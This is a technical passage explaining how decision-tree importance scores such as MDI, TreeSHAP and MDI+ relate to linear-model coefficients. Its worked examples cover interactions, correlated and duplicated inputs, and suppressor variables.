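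CART splits on cough first, because that lowers the variance by 625, while splitting on fever would lower it by 400. Splitting the coughing patients by fever then lowers it by another 800, so fever ranks first, with 800 to 625, even though cough seems the more important input. If the tree had started with fever, its four predictions and the total of 1,425 would have been the same, but fever would have scored 400 and cough 1,025.

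Lundberg and colleagues compare this tree with one where a cough alone adds no risk. That tree splits on fever first and predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Cough scores 800 there, so making it matter more lowers its score to 625. Lundberg and colleagues call a score inconsistent if it can fall when an input matters more, and conclude that MDI is not a reliable measure of global importance.

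That conclusion is right for someone who wants to know which symptom the model's output depends on more. The scores of 800 and 625 still correctly measure how much each split reduced the error in this tree. Raskutti and colleagues similarly argue that MDI doesn't correspond to any single notion of importance in the population, because it mixes an input's association with the outcome, its overlap with other inputs and the algorithm's choices.

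### Counting splits and measuring depth

Two simpler scores use only the shape of the tree. One is the number of nodes that split on an input. The other is the average depth at which an input first appears, where a smaller depth means a more important input. Google's *Variable importances*, a page in its guide to decision trees, lists both. For the flats and the patients, the table compares these scores with MDI and the average absolute SHAP value.

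| Score | Area | Distance | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 22,050 | 10,200 | 625 | 800 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Depth of first split | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 140 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

Distance ranks above area by number of splits, although its MDI is less than half as large. The split at the root affects all six flats but counts the same as the split that separates the two largest. Split counts and MDI disagree most when the tree uses one input for a single large split near the top and another for many small splits further down. (Fever has two splits because Lundberg and colleagues' tree also uses it to split the patients without a cough, whose predictions differ so little that both round to 0.) Google warns that a high count can even be a bad sign. A tree may split repeatedly on a case's identification number, which has many values to split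 on but doesn't help predict new cases.

Minimal depth ranks inputs by the distance from the root to their first split, so the input the algorithm splits on first ranks highest. *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) uses this measure because it doesn't rely on prediction error, which can be misleading when one class is rare. But minimal depth doesn't account for how much a split reduces impurity. In the tree with inputs A, B and C, it ranks B and C equal, although B's MDI is 71% higher than C's.

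Depth and MDI can also rank two inputs in opposite orders, as they do for cough and fever. Scornet finds the same disagreement when the outcome is proportional to the product of two independent inputs with identical roles. After two levels of splits, the input that the tree uses second has an MDI 25% higher than the one it uses first. When inputs are independent and their effects add up, the largest decreases in impurity come in the first levels, so the two scores are more likely to agree.

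### Credit for backup splits

In some trees, an input can also receive a score without ever being split on. If a case has no value for the input at a split, rpart uses a surrogate split (unrelated to a surrogate model), which is a split on another input that sends most cases the same way. An input's score in rpart is the sum of the falls in impurity from its own splits, plus part of the fall from every split for which it is a surrogate.

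Therneau and Atkinson illustrate this with 146 prostate cancer patients. The tree splits first on tumour grade and never on the Gleason score, another grading of the tumour. A split on the Gleason score would send 126 patients the same way as the split on grade. Sending everyone to the larger side would already get 85 right, so the credit depends on the improvement over that:

$$\frac{126-85}{146-85} = 0.67.$$

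The split on grade lowers the Gini index by 0.071. Grade gets full credit for that drop, and the Gleason score also gets credit for 67% of it, or 0.048, so the importance scores add up to more than the total fall in impurity.

Scikit-learn handles missing values without backup splits. At each split, it tries sending all the cases with missing values left and then right, and keeps the better choice. Its importance score counts only the falls from an input's own splits, so for the same tree it would give the Gleason score an importance of zero. An input could therefore rank near the top in one program and last in the other, even if both fitted the same tree.

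Therneau and Atkinson defend the extra credit with the example of two nearly identical inputs. Without the credit, the two would split the importance and each would look weaker than it should. That is a good reason to include the credit when trying to find which inputs carry information about the outcome, but not when trying to find which inputs the model used.

### TreeSHAP

SHAP values need the expected prediction when only some inputs are known, which is easy to estimate with a tree. TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, starts at the root. At a split on a known input, it follows the case's branch, and at a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by each branch's share of the training cases. If only flat E's distance is known, the estimate is 4/6 × 875 + 2/6 × 1,220 = €990, the figure used earlier for its SHAP values.

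Repeating this for every set of known inputs would take too long, as it does for LMG, so TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. Lundberg and colleagues report that it takes 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 100 inputs and 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep.

For a patient with both symptoms, the values are 35 for cough and 30 for fever. Their sum, 65, is the difference between the prediction of 90 and the average of 25. Over all four groups, the mean absolute values are 25 for cough and 20 for fever, so cough ranks first. Permutation importance gives the same order.

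TreeSHAP and MDI can disagree partly because TreeSHAP averages over orders. Another reason is that MDI uses squared differences, so it gives more weight to a rare but large effect, as the standardised coefficient did with the roof terrace. MDI also measures the reduction in training error, while SHAP values describe the predictions, whether or not they are accurate.

This procedure is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. The interventional version estimates marginal SHAP values instead. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions differ when inputs are correlated.

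The path-dependent version can then depend on how the tree is built as well as on what it predicts. Filom and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, construct two trees that make identical predictions from two inputs. The prediction is 2.03 if the second input is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if the first input is negative and 2 if it is positive. One tree splits on the first input at the root and the other on the second, and the two root splits are so close in impurity that CART could easily produce either tree. These are the SHAP values for the 27% of cases with a prediction of 1:

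| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with the second input | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with the first input | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

An analyst who wants to know what drives a model's predictions should therefore use the interventional version, or at least report which version produced the ranking.

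### Averaging over a forest

A random forest's MDI is the average of its trees' MDI scores. The trees differ because each one is trained on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement, and because only a random selection of the inputs is available at each node. For numerical outcomes, Scornet gives the default size of this selection as a third of the inputs.

This variety partly solves the problem of order. If each node considered one symptom at random, about half the trees would start with cough and half with fever. Ignoring variation between samples, cough's score would average (625 + 1,025)/2 = 825 and fever's (800 + 400)/2 = 600, so cough would rank first. These averages are Shapley values that divide the explained variance between the symptoms, just as LMG divides the R squared of a linear model among its inputs.

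*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) shows that a forest's MDI scores equal Shapley values under certain conditions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says consistency requires infinitely many fully grown trees that choose their splits completely at random. Ordinary forests instead pick the best input from those available at each node. With 30 inputs and the default setting, ten are available each time. Scornet recommends averaging over many shallow trees when inputs interact or are correlated, even if a single tree would predict well enough.

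## When the two rankings must agree

The order in which a tree splits on its inputs can decide which input ranks first, as it did with cough and fever. For one class of data, however, the split order no longer affects the ranking once the sample is large enough, and the tree's MDI then ranks the inputs exactly as a linear model's standardised coefficients do. Scornet proves the part of this result that concerns MDI.

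### Independent inputs whose effects add up

Suppose the outcome is

$$Y = m_1(X_1) + \dots + m_p(X_p) + \varepsilon,$$

where $m_j$ is the effect of input $j$ and can have any continuous shape, $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise, and the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. By Scornet's Theorem 3, the MDI of each input then approaches the variance of its own effect, $\mathrm{Var}(m_j(X_j))$. The tree has to be deep enough to get close to that value, and the sample has to be large enough for a tree of that depth.

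The proof uses the fact that if area and distance are independent, splitting a group of flats by area doesn't change the distribution of distance on either side. The split can therefore lower only the variance that comes from area's effect. At the root, that variance is $\mathrm{Var}(m_1(X_1))$. In the leaves of a deep tree it is close to zero, because CART fits additive outcomes more and more closely as the tree and the sample grow. Splits on area must have removed all of it, so area's MDI equals the full variance at the root, whatever the order of the splits.

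The scores from every large tree therefore approach the same limit, and so do a forest's, because averaging over trees only reduces their random variation. This limit is also the only reasonable measure of how much variance each input explains, since the variances of independent effects add up to the variance of their sum. Raskutti and colleagues are right that MDI in general corresponds to no single notion of importance, but here it corresponds to explained variance.

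### The linear case

Scornet's Theorem 4 covers straight-line effects, where it is possible to follow the calculation split by split. Take an input with coefficient $a$ and a group of cases in which that input is uniform over an interval of width $w$. Wherever the split falls, the midpoints of the two parts are $w/2$ apart, so their mean outcomes differ by $aw/2$. The fall in variance is the square of that difference times the shares of cases on the two sides, which is largest when the split is in the middle:

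$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\Big(\frac{aw}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{a^2w^2}{16}.$$

The first split on the input has $w = 1$ and lowers the variance by $a^2/16$. Each part is then half as wide, so splitting it again lowers its variance by a quarter as much, and the two parts together contain all the cases. The falls form a geometric series:

$$\frac{a^2}{16}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots\Big) = \frac{a^2}{16}\cdot\frac{4}{3} = \frac{a^2}{12}.$$

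A uniform input between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so this is the squared coefficient times the input's variance, which agrees with Theorem 3. Splits on other inputs divide the groups further but don't change the width of this input's interval, so the series stays the same.

With three inputs whose coefficients are 3, 2 and 1, the tree always splits on the input with the largest product of coefficient and interval width. It splits on the first input, then the second, then the first again, even though the first input's interval is now half as wide. The second and third inputs then tie, so the third gets its first split at the fourth or fifth level.

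| Coefficient | MDI after 1 level | After 3 levels | After 6 levels | Limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 7% |

Stopping early can leave an input with a score of zero, but it can't reverse the order in this example. The first split on an input with a larger coefficient always adds more to its score than the first split on an input with a smaller coefficient adds to its own, and the same is true of the second split and every later one.

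The square of an input's standardised coefficient equals the limit of its MDI divided by the variance of the outcome. Squaring positive numbers keeps their order, so the two rankings are identical, but it widens the relative gaps between the scores. The standardised coefficients here are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, or 50%, 33% and 17% as shares. Someone comparing bar charts of the two scores could conclude that the tree relies much more heavily on the first input, even though both charts contain the same information. Taking the square root of each MDI score removes the difference.

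The agreement extends to some other scores, but not all. When the inputs are independent, absolute t-statistics, LMG and PMVD rank them in the same order as standardised coefficients in a large sample. Scornet also points out that permutation importance converges to twice the limit of MDI. In the linear model of the six flats, area and distance explain variances of 26,667 and 10,000, and their permutation scores are double these, at 53,333 and 20,000. Raw coefficients give the same order in the three-input example only because all three inputs have the same spread. Mean absolute SHAP values can still give a different order, as they did for the roof terrace and the balcony.

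### Ways for the agreement to fail

The result needs several conditions, and each of them is a possible cause of disagreement when it doesn't hold:

- The inputs are independent. Otherwise a split on one input also changes the distribution of another, and in Scornet's example with two correlated inputs only their combined score has a definite limit.
- The effects are straight lines. MDI approaches the variance of a curved effect as well, but a linear model scores only the straight-line part of it.
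- The inputs don't interact. When the outcome is a product of the inputs, two trees with the same predictions can score them differently.
- There are enough data. Scornet was unable to derive how fast the scores approach their limits, so the theorems don't tell an analyst whether 500 cases are enough.
- The tree is neither too shallow nor fully grown.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Six flats are a small sample, yet both models still rank area first. Part of the result also holds when some of the conditions fail. Suppose the inputs form two groups that are independent of each other and whose effects add up. By Scornet's Theorem 2, each group's total MDI then equals the variance of its combined effect, provided that the tree fits well enough. In that case, a correlation between area and number of rooms can change the ranking of those two inputs without affecting their joint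 importance relative to distance.

A tree's depth can reverse a ranking even when every other condition on the effects holds. Suppose a uniform input has a straight-line effect with a variance of 1, and an independent yes-or-no input has an effect with a variance of 0.8. A linear model ranks the uniform input first. In a tree, one split on the yes-or-no input removes all 0.8 of its variance, but the first split on the uniform input removes only 0.75. A two-level tree therefore ranks the yes-or-no input first. A third level adds 0.19 to the uniform input's total, bringing it to 0.94 and putting it first again.

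Growing the tree too far causes a different error, because the late splits fit noise, which adds to the MDI of the inputs they use. *Just add noise* calculates the shares of MDI for a normally distributed input and a yes-or-no input, each with an effect whose variance is 1, and noise that also has a variance of 1. The standardised coefficients are equal, but in a fully grown tree the shares approach 2/3 for the continuous input and 1/3 for the yes-or-no input. The tree can split on the yes-or-no input only once along any path, so the noise adds only to the continuous input's MDI. If the yes-or-no input's effect had a variance of 1.5 instead, the paper's theorem would give it an MDI of 1.5 and the continuous input an MDI of 2, the reverse of the linear model's ranking.

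Noise does less damage when all the inputs are continuous. Scornet simulated three independent, normally distributed inputs whose effects have variances of 1, 2 and 3, with a noise variance of 3. Fully grown forests overestimated the first input's importance by about 1. This suggests that the forests divided the noise variance equally among the three inputs, which would make their importance scores more alike but keep their order. Scornet also limited trees to $n^{0.6}$ leaves, or about 63 leaves for 1,000 cases. The scores from these trees moved towards the correct values, though slowly when the data contained no noise.

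### A tree as a linear regression on its splits

Scornet's theorems are about limits under strict conditions. A second link between linear models and decision trees is exact for any fitted regression tree, regardless of sample size or how the inputs are related. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (Klusowski and Tian, 2021) expresses a tree's prediction as a weighted sum with one term for each split. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to show that MDI is an R squared from a linear regression.

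To build the regression, make one new column of data for each split. A case that doesn't reach the split gets a zero. Cases on the two sides get values with opposite signs, chosen so that the column adds up to zero. Suppose the tree for the six flats stopped after two splits, the first on area at 70 m² and the second on distance at 3 km among the four smaller flats. Up to a scale factor, which makes no difference to the fit, the columns are:

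| Flat | Rent (€) | Area split | Distance split | Prediction (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820 | −1 | 1 | 875 |
| B | 580 | −1 | −1 | 695 |
| C | 930 | −1 | 1 | 875 |
| D | 810 | −1 | −1 | 695 |
| E | 1,220 | 2 | 0 | 1,100 |
| F | 980 | 2 | 0 | 1,100 |

Least squares on these two columns gives

rent = 890 + 105 × area split + 90 × distance split,

and its predictions are exactly those of the tree. Now keep only the area column. The predictions become €785 for the four smaller flats and €1,100 for the two largest, and their variance is 22,050, which is area's MDI. Dividing by the total variance of 37,667 gives an R squared of 0.585. The distance column alone explains a variance of 5,400, which is the MDI of distance in this tree, and has an R squared of 0.143. The two add up to the tree's R squared of 0.729.

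In general,

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDI}_j}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = R^2 \text{ of the regression on the columns for input } j\text{'s splits.}$$

An input with several splits has several columns, and the regression uses all of them. For example, the original tree also splits the two largest flats by distance. That adds a second distance column and raises the MDI of distance from 5,400 to 10,200.

The identity works because the columns are uncorrelated. If two splits are in different branches, one column is zero wherever the other isn't. If one split is below the other, the upper split's column is constant over the cases that reach the lower split, and the lower split's column adds up to zero over those cases. Removing some columns therefore doesn't change the coefficients of the rest, and the shares of R squared add up without averaging over the orders in which columns enter the model. This holds even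 if the original inputs are strongly correlated.

The identity weakens Zhao and Hastie's contrast between linear coefficients and MDI. With uncorrelated inputs, a squared standardised coefficient is an input's share of R squared in a linear regression, and MDI divided by the outcome's variance is always such a share. So both scores can measure how much of the outcome's variation an input accounts for.

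They differ in the columns that go into the regression. A linear model gives each input one column of its recorded values, while a tree gives it a column for every split on that input, and CART uses the outcomes to choose the thresholds and groups. The distance column above compares only flats smaller than 70 m², so its R squared depends on where the tree split on area. Similarly, the fever column in the cough-and-fever tree covers only patients with a cough, which is why fever could rank first. A share of R squared for "fever among people who cough" is a legitimate quantity, but few people mean this when they ask how important fever is.

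### MDI+

The regression also shows why noise inflates MDI. Its R squared is computed on the same cases it was fitted to, so overfitting raises it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, when splits are fixed independently of the noise, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ raises an input's expected MDI by $\sigma^2/n$ for each of its splits. With 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 3, an input with 100 splits gains 0.3 and an input with 10 splits gains 0.03. The bias is probably larger in practice, because CART uses the same noisy outcomes to choose the splits.

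Their replacement score, MDI+, keeps the regression but changes how it is fitted and evaluated. For each tree in a forest:

1. Make the columns for the splits, and add the recorded values of every input that the tree splits on.
2. Fit a penalised regression, such as ridge or logistic regression, on all the cases, including those that the tree's random sample left out.
3. For each input, predict every case from that input's columns alone, with all other columns set to their means and with coefficients estimated without the case in question.
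4. Compare these predictions with the outcomes, using R squared or another measure of fit.

The score is the average over the trees. The first step makes the score a hybrid of the two approaches, because an input can get credit for a straight-line effect that a tree would need many splits to approximate. *Local MDI+* scores a single case by multiplying each coefficient by the case's value in that column. In the plain two-split regression above, this product is −105 for flat A's area and 90 for its distance.

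Agarwal and colleagues tested MDI+ on inputs from four real datasets with simulated outcomes, so they knew which inputs mattered. They measured how often a relevant input ranked above an irrelevant one. MDI+ did best throughout the regression simulations, often beating the next best score by more than 10%, and its lead was largest when the outcomes were noisy. An outcome made of straight-line effects favours a score that includes the recorded values, but MDI+ also led when the outcome depended only on whether pairs of inputs both exceeded a threshold, which should suit ordinary trees.

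They then ranked 5,000 genes by their importance for predicting how 472 cancer cell lines respond to each of 24 drugs, and repeated this for 32 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. For 22 of the drugs, fewer different genes appeared in the top ten across these divisions under MDI+ than under any other score. Stability doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, but Nutlin-3 allows some check because earlier research had identified a gene, MDM2, that predicts response to it. MDI+ ranked MDM2 17th, TreeSHAP 30th, ordinary MDI 35th and permutation importance 53rd, all from random forests trained on the same data.

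## When inputs are correlated

Scornet's proof that the two rankings agree requires independent inputs, but real inputs are seldom independent. Larger flats usually have more rooms, and older workers usually have more experience. Scornet also analyses a case with two correlated inputs, where the linear model and the tree can rank the inputs in different orders even though the effects are linear, the inputs don't interact and the sample is arbitrarily large.

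### A reversal with three inputs

The outcome in Scornet's Model 6 is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + aX_3 + \varepsilon.$$

Each input is uniform between 0 and 1, and $X_3$ is independent of the other two. The pair $(X_1, X_2)$ always falls inside one of $2^\beta$ equal squares along the diagonal. With four squares ($\beta = 2$), if $X_1$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, so is $X_2$, but within that square the two vary independently. Their overall correlation is $1 - 4^{-\beta}$, which is 0 for one square, 0.75 for two and 0.94 for four.

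If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were independent, making the first split on $X_1$ at 0.5 would produce two groups whose mean outcomes differ by 0.5, and the variance would fall by 1/16. In Model 6, cases with a low $X_1$ also have a low $X_2$, so the means differ by 1 and the variance falls by 1/4. This reduction includes the effect of $X_2$ as well as that of $X_1$. A split on $X_3$ lowers the variance by $a^2/16$, which is more than 1/4 only if $|a| > 2$. Otherwise the tree splits first on $X_1$ or $X_2$, as Scornet's Proposition 4 states.

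Now let $a = 1.2$ and use four squares. All three inputs have the same spread, so raw and standardised coefficients both rank $X_3$ first. For a tree that uses $X_1$ before $X_2$, the scores follow from Scornet's Theorem 6 and the proof of Lemma 4:

1. Two levels of splits on $X_1$ separate the four squares. The first lowers the variance by 1/4 and the second by 1/16, which makes 0.3125.
2. Each group now lies within one square of side 1/4, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Each has a variance of $(1/4)^2/12 = 0.0052$ there, and later splits add that amount to its score.
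3. $X_1$ therefore ends with 0.318 and $X_2$ with 0.005. Their sum, 0.323, is the variance of $X_1 + X_2$, as Theorem 6 requires.
4. $X_3$ is independent of the others and scores $a^2/12 = 0.120$.

At every early split, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would reduce the variance by the same amount, so chance differences in the sample determine which one the tree uses. A tree that uses $X_2$ first is just as likely, and averaging the two trees gives each input an importance of 0.161.

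| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Rank of $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | First |
| MDI, tree that uses $X_1$ first | 0.318 | 0.005 | 0.120 | Second |
| MDI, tree that uses $X_2$ first | 0.005 | 0.318 | 0.120 | Second |
| MDI, average of the two trees | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.120 | Last |

So $X_3$ ranks first in the linear model and last in the averaged trees. With this correlation, the same reversal happens for any $a$ between 1 and 1.39. LMG shares from the same linear regression are also 0.161, 0.161 and 0.120, so the type of model isn't really the cause.

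The direction of the effect depends on the signs of the correlation and the coefficients. Scornet notes that a negative correlation, or coefficients of opposite sign, makes a tree favour the independent input instead. If the outcome were $X_1 - X_2 + 0.4X_3$, the variance of $X_1 - X_2$ would be 0.010, because the two inputs nearly cancel. $X_3$ would rank first with 0.013 no matter how a tree divided the 0.010 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, even though its coefficient is the smallest in magnitude.

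### Which question each ranking answers

In Model 6, as in the wage data, the comparison a coefficient describes is mostly hypothetical. Raising $X_1$ by 0.5 without changing $X_2$ produces a combination that never occurs in the data. But if the equation is causal and someone can change each input separately, $X_3$ does have the largest effect per unit.

The averaged trees measure how much variation an input accounts for, including variation it shares with its correlated partner. Someone who can measure only one input should choose $X_1$ or $X_2$, since either accounts for a variance of 0.318 on its own and $X_3$ for only 0.120. But someone who has all three and wants to stop measuring one should also drop $X_1$ or $X_2$, because losing either one lowers the explained variance by only 0.005 as long as the other remains.

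Scores based on dropping an input shrink as correlation rises. In a linear model with two inputs, dropping one reduces the explained variance by its squared coefficient times its variance times $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This reduction is 96% of its value for independent inputs when $\rho$ is 0.2, and 36% when $\rho$ is 0.8. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found this pattern in simulations with 2,000 cases. All the methods it compared identified the important input of a linear model at a correlation of 0.2, but that input's leave-one-out score was smaller at 0.8.

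### Duplicated inputs

In the extreme case of correlation, two inputs are identical. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which the outcome equals both inputs. The formulas $Y = X_2$ and $Y = \tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ then always make the same prediction, but $X_1$ has no weight in the first and half the weight in the second. Their predictions would differ only if the inputs did. For example, if $X_1$ were 2 and $X_2$ were 0, the first formula would predict 0 and the second 1. Since the inputs never differ, no amount of data can show which coefficients are right.

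Suppose the letting agency records each flat's area in square metres and again in square feet. Least squares no longer has a unique answer, because the denominator in the formula for the coefficients is zero. The ranking depends on how the software chooses among equally good fits:

| Method | Area (m²) | Area (sq ft) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient, one copy left out | 0.84 | 0 | −0.52 |
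| Standardised coefficient, smallest squared weights | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.52 |
| MDI, one tree | 22,050 | 0 | 10,200 |
| MDI, average of trees that break ties evenly | 11,025 | 11,025 | 10,200 |

When both methods share the credit evenly between the two copies of area, distance comes first for the linear model and last for the trees. Sharing halves each copy's coefficient, which cuts the squared coefficient to a quarter, but it only halves the MDI. The same happens to $X_1$ and $X_2$ in Model 6. With a third copy of area, the averaged trees would give each copy an MDI of 7,350, and distance would come first for the trees too, even though the flats had not changed.

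On standardised inputs, the lasso doesn't determine how to divide the weight between the two copies either. Its penalty depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the same whether one copy gets all the weight or both share it, so the division depends on the fitting algorithm. On unscaled inputs, the lasso gives the weight to square feet, because the same contribution to the rent needs a coefficient about eleven times smaller than in square metres. Ridge regression on standardised inputs always divides the weight equally, because this minimises the sum of the squared coefficients.

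In a single tree, the two copies of area also tie at each split on area. In Raskutti and colleagues' yes-or-no version, one split explains the outcome completely, so the copy used for that split gets the whole score and the other gets zero. In a forest, different trees can use different copies, so both can get positive scores. Neither copy adds anything once the other is known, so a positive score in a forest doesn't show that the model needs the input.

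Near-copies behave much the same way. Raskutti and colleagues simulated three pairs of nearly identical inputs, with an outcome that depended equally on both members of each pair, and added twelve irrelevant inputs. With 500 cases, the lasso set the coefficients of the near-copies to zero, while a CART tree's MDI gave them high importance. Refitting a flexible model without each input in turn gave all six so little importance that their scores were hard to tell from those of the irrelevant inputs. An analyst who kept only the inputs with high scores on that test could discard both members of a pair and lose the information they shared.

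### Rankings that change between fits

Ties and near-ties also make a ranking unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies this mainly in gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads retrained gradient boosting models on a breast-cancer dataset with different random seeds. For one pair of highly correlated inputs, two models ranked them in opposite orders 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

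Caraker and colleagues prove that if some equally acceptable models rank $X_1$ above $X_2$ and others do the reverse, no ranking can at once match each model's own scores, stay the same for every model and avoid ties. A ranking without ties must put one input above the other, so if it is the same for every model, it contradicts those that score the inputs the other way round. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. That suits someone asking what models of this kind usually learn, but a bank explaining a refusal has to describe the one model it used.

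How unevenly a model divides credit between correlated inputs depends on how it is built. In a forest, the trees are independent, so the shares of two interchangeable inputs become more equal as trees are added. In boosting, the input used first leaves less for the other to explain. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two inputs' shares, which is 5.3 at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. The ratios they measured were much smaller, 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees with three levels, so the formula gives the direction of the effect better than its size.

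The lasso can keep more than one input from a correlated group. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In a large sample, both coefficients equal $1 - \lambda/(1+\rho)$, so both inputs stay in the model until $\lambda$ reaches $1+\rho$, when both coefficients become zero.

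Ordinary least squares has no random seed, but its coefficients vary from sample to sample, and they vary more when inputs are correlated. In Model 6 with four squares, the standard errors of the first two coefficients are 2.9 times what they would be without the correlation. With 200 cases and a noise standard deviation of 1, they are about 0.70, compared with 0.24 for $X_3$. The true coefficients are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the estimates from a single sample could easily fall in any order.

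### Suppressor inputs

Statisticians use the term suppressor for an input that has no association with the outcome and helps only by removing noise from another input. For example, suppose a shop weighs filled jars to find the weight of their contents. The weight of an empty jar is unrelated to how much it will hold when filled, but subtracting it from the total gives the exact weight of the contents.

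Let $s$ be a signal and $n$ noise, and let the inputs be $X_1 = s + n$, $X_2 = n$ and an unrelated $X_3$. The outcome is

$$Y = X_1 - X_2 + 0.8X_3 = s + 0.8X_3,$$

where $s$, $n$ and $X_3$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The linear model recovers this formula and gives the suppressor $X_2$ a larger coefficient than $X_3$.

A first split on $X_2$ doesn't reduce the variance at all, because cases with high and low values of $X_2$ have the same mean outcome. On its own, $X_3$ explains a variance of 0.64 and $X_1$ explains 0.5. A single split on a normally distributed input captures $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance the input explains, so a split on $X_3$ reduces the variance by 0.41 and a split on $X_1$ reduces it by 0.32. The tree splits first on $X_3$, and then on $X_1$ in both branches.

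| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 1.41 | −1 | 0.8 |
| MDI, tree with two levels | 0.32 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Explained variance lost without the input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Again, the linear model ranks $X_3$ last and the tree ranks it first. A deeper tree does use the suppressor, $X_2$. Once splits have narrowed the range of $X_1$, a high $X_2$ implies a low signal, so $X_2$ becomes informative. In a deep enough tree with enough data, the sum of the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ approaches 1, the variance of the signal.

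Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor should count as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proposes that an input can be important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. In its example, which follows one that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014, a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs classifies every case correctly, although the second input alone can't do better than chance. Under the proposed rule, any credit for that second input is a false positive. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular explanation methods on linear data with known answers, and many performed poorly by this standard when suppressors were present.

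Such false positives can have practical consequences. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists permutation importance among the methods that credit suppressors. It gives the example of a protected attribute that scores highly, though the model may only be using it to remove related variation from other inputs. Telling people to change a suppressor to get a better outcome is also futile, because the real outcome doesn't depend on it. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly notes that a watermark in an image could score highly because it helps the model correct other inputs, even if it carries no information about the right answer.

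But the rule gives the wrong answer for someone who maintains the model, because removing $X_2$ lowers the linear model's R squared from 1 to 0.70. Similarly, the shop can't calculate the weight of the contents without the weight of the empty jar. The rule would also exclude inputs that matter only in combination, like the two coins in Ewald and colleagues' example. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that scoring inputs one at a time is insufficient.

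*cc-Shapley* treats suppression as a form of collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated causes when their common effect is held fixed. Here the signal and the noise both affect $X_1$. Among cases with the same $X_1$, those with more noise must have less signal, which is why $X_2$ gets a coefficient of −1. On this account, the coefficient is correct for predicting $Y$ but wrong as a description of what influences $Y$.

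One possible remedy is to score each input by how it depends on the signal instead of how the model combines the inputs. In the version of the example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the signal enters the first input with a weight of 1 and the second, the suppressor, with a weight of 0, so the suppressor gets a score of zero. Like any method that scores inputs one at a time, this approach can miss joint effects.

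Another is whitening, which replaces the inputs with uncorrelated ones that each have a variance of 1. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether this can remove a suppressor's influence. In the example above, the answer depends on how the whitening adjusts the inputs for each other. If the new inputs stay as close as possible to the old ones, the one that replaces $X_2$ accounts for 20% of the signal's variance. If the procedure keeps $X_2$ and removes its influence from $X_1$, that share is zero, and if it keeps $X_1$ and adjusts $X_2$, the share is 50%.

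### Comparing regression and forests across correlations

Grömping's *Dependence of Variable Importance in Random Forests* describes a simulation that supplements her 2009 article comparing linear regression with random forests. The outcome depends on four inputs with coefficients of 4, 1, 1 and 0.3. Neighbouring inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, inputs two places apart $\rho^2$, and the first and last $\rho^3$. She varied $\rho$ from −0.9 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, generated 100 datasets for each value, and compared the first input's average share of importance in the forests with its true LMG and PMVD shares. The forests used either CART trees or trees that choose their inputs by significance tests, with between one and four inputs available at each split.

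The coefficients are fixed in this design, but how much each input explains on its own depends heavily on the correlation $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0, the last input alone accounts for 0.5% of the variance that all four explain together. When $\rho$ is 0.9, it accounts for 67%, because it carries most of the information in the first input. Adding it to the other three still contributes only 0.05% of that variance. A forest that considers one random input at each split often has to split on the last input, and those splits work well when the correlation is high.

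In her 2015 review, Grömping describes the difference between CART-based and conditional forests as another instance of the difference between LMG and PMVD. Some scores mostly reflect what an input explains alone, while others mostly reflect what it adds to the other inputs. *Variable Importance Scores* (2021) found that scores from many methods match an input's predictive power alone better than its predictive power given the other inputs. Such scores will tend to rank an input like Grömping's fourth much higher than a ranking by coefficient would.

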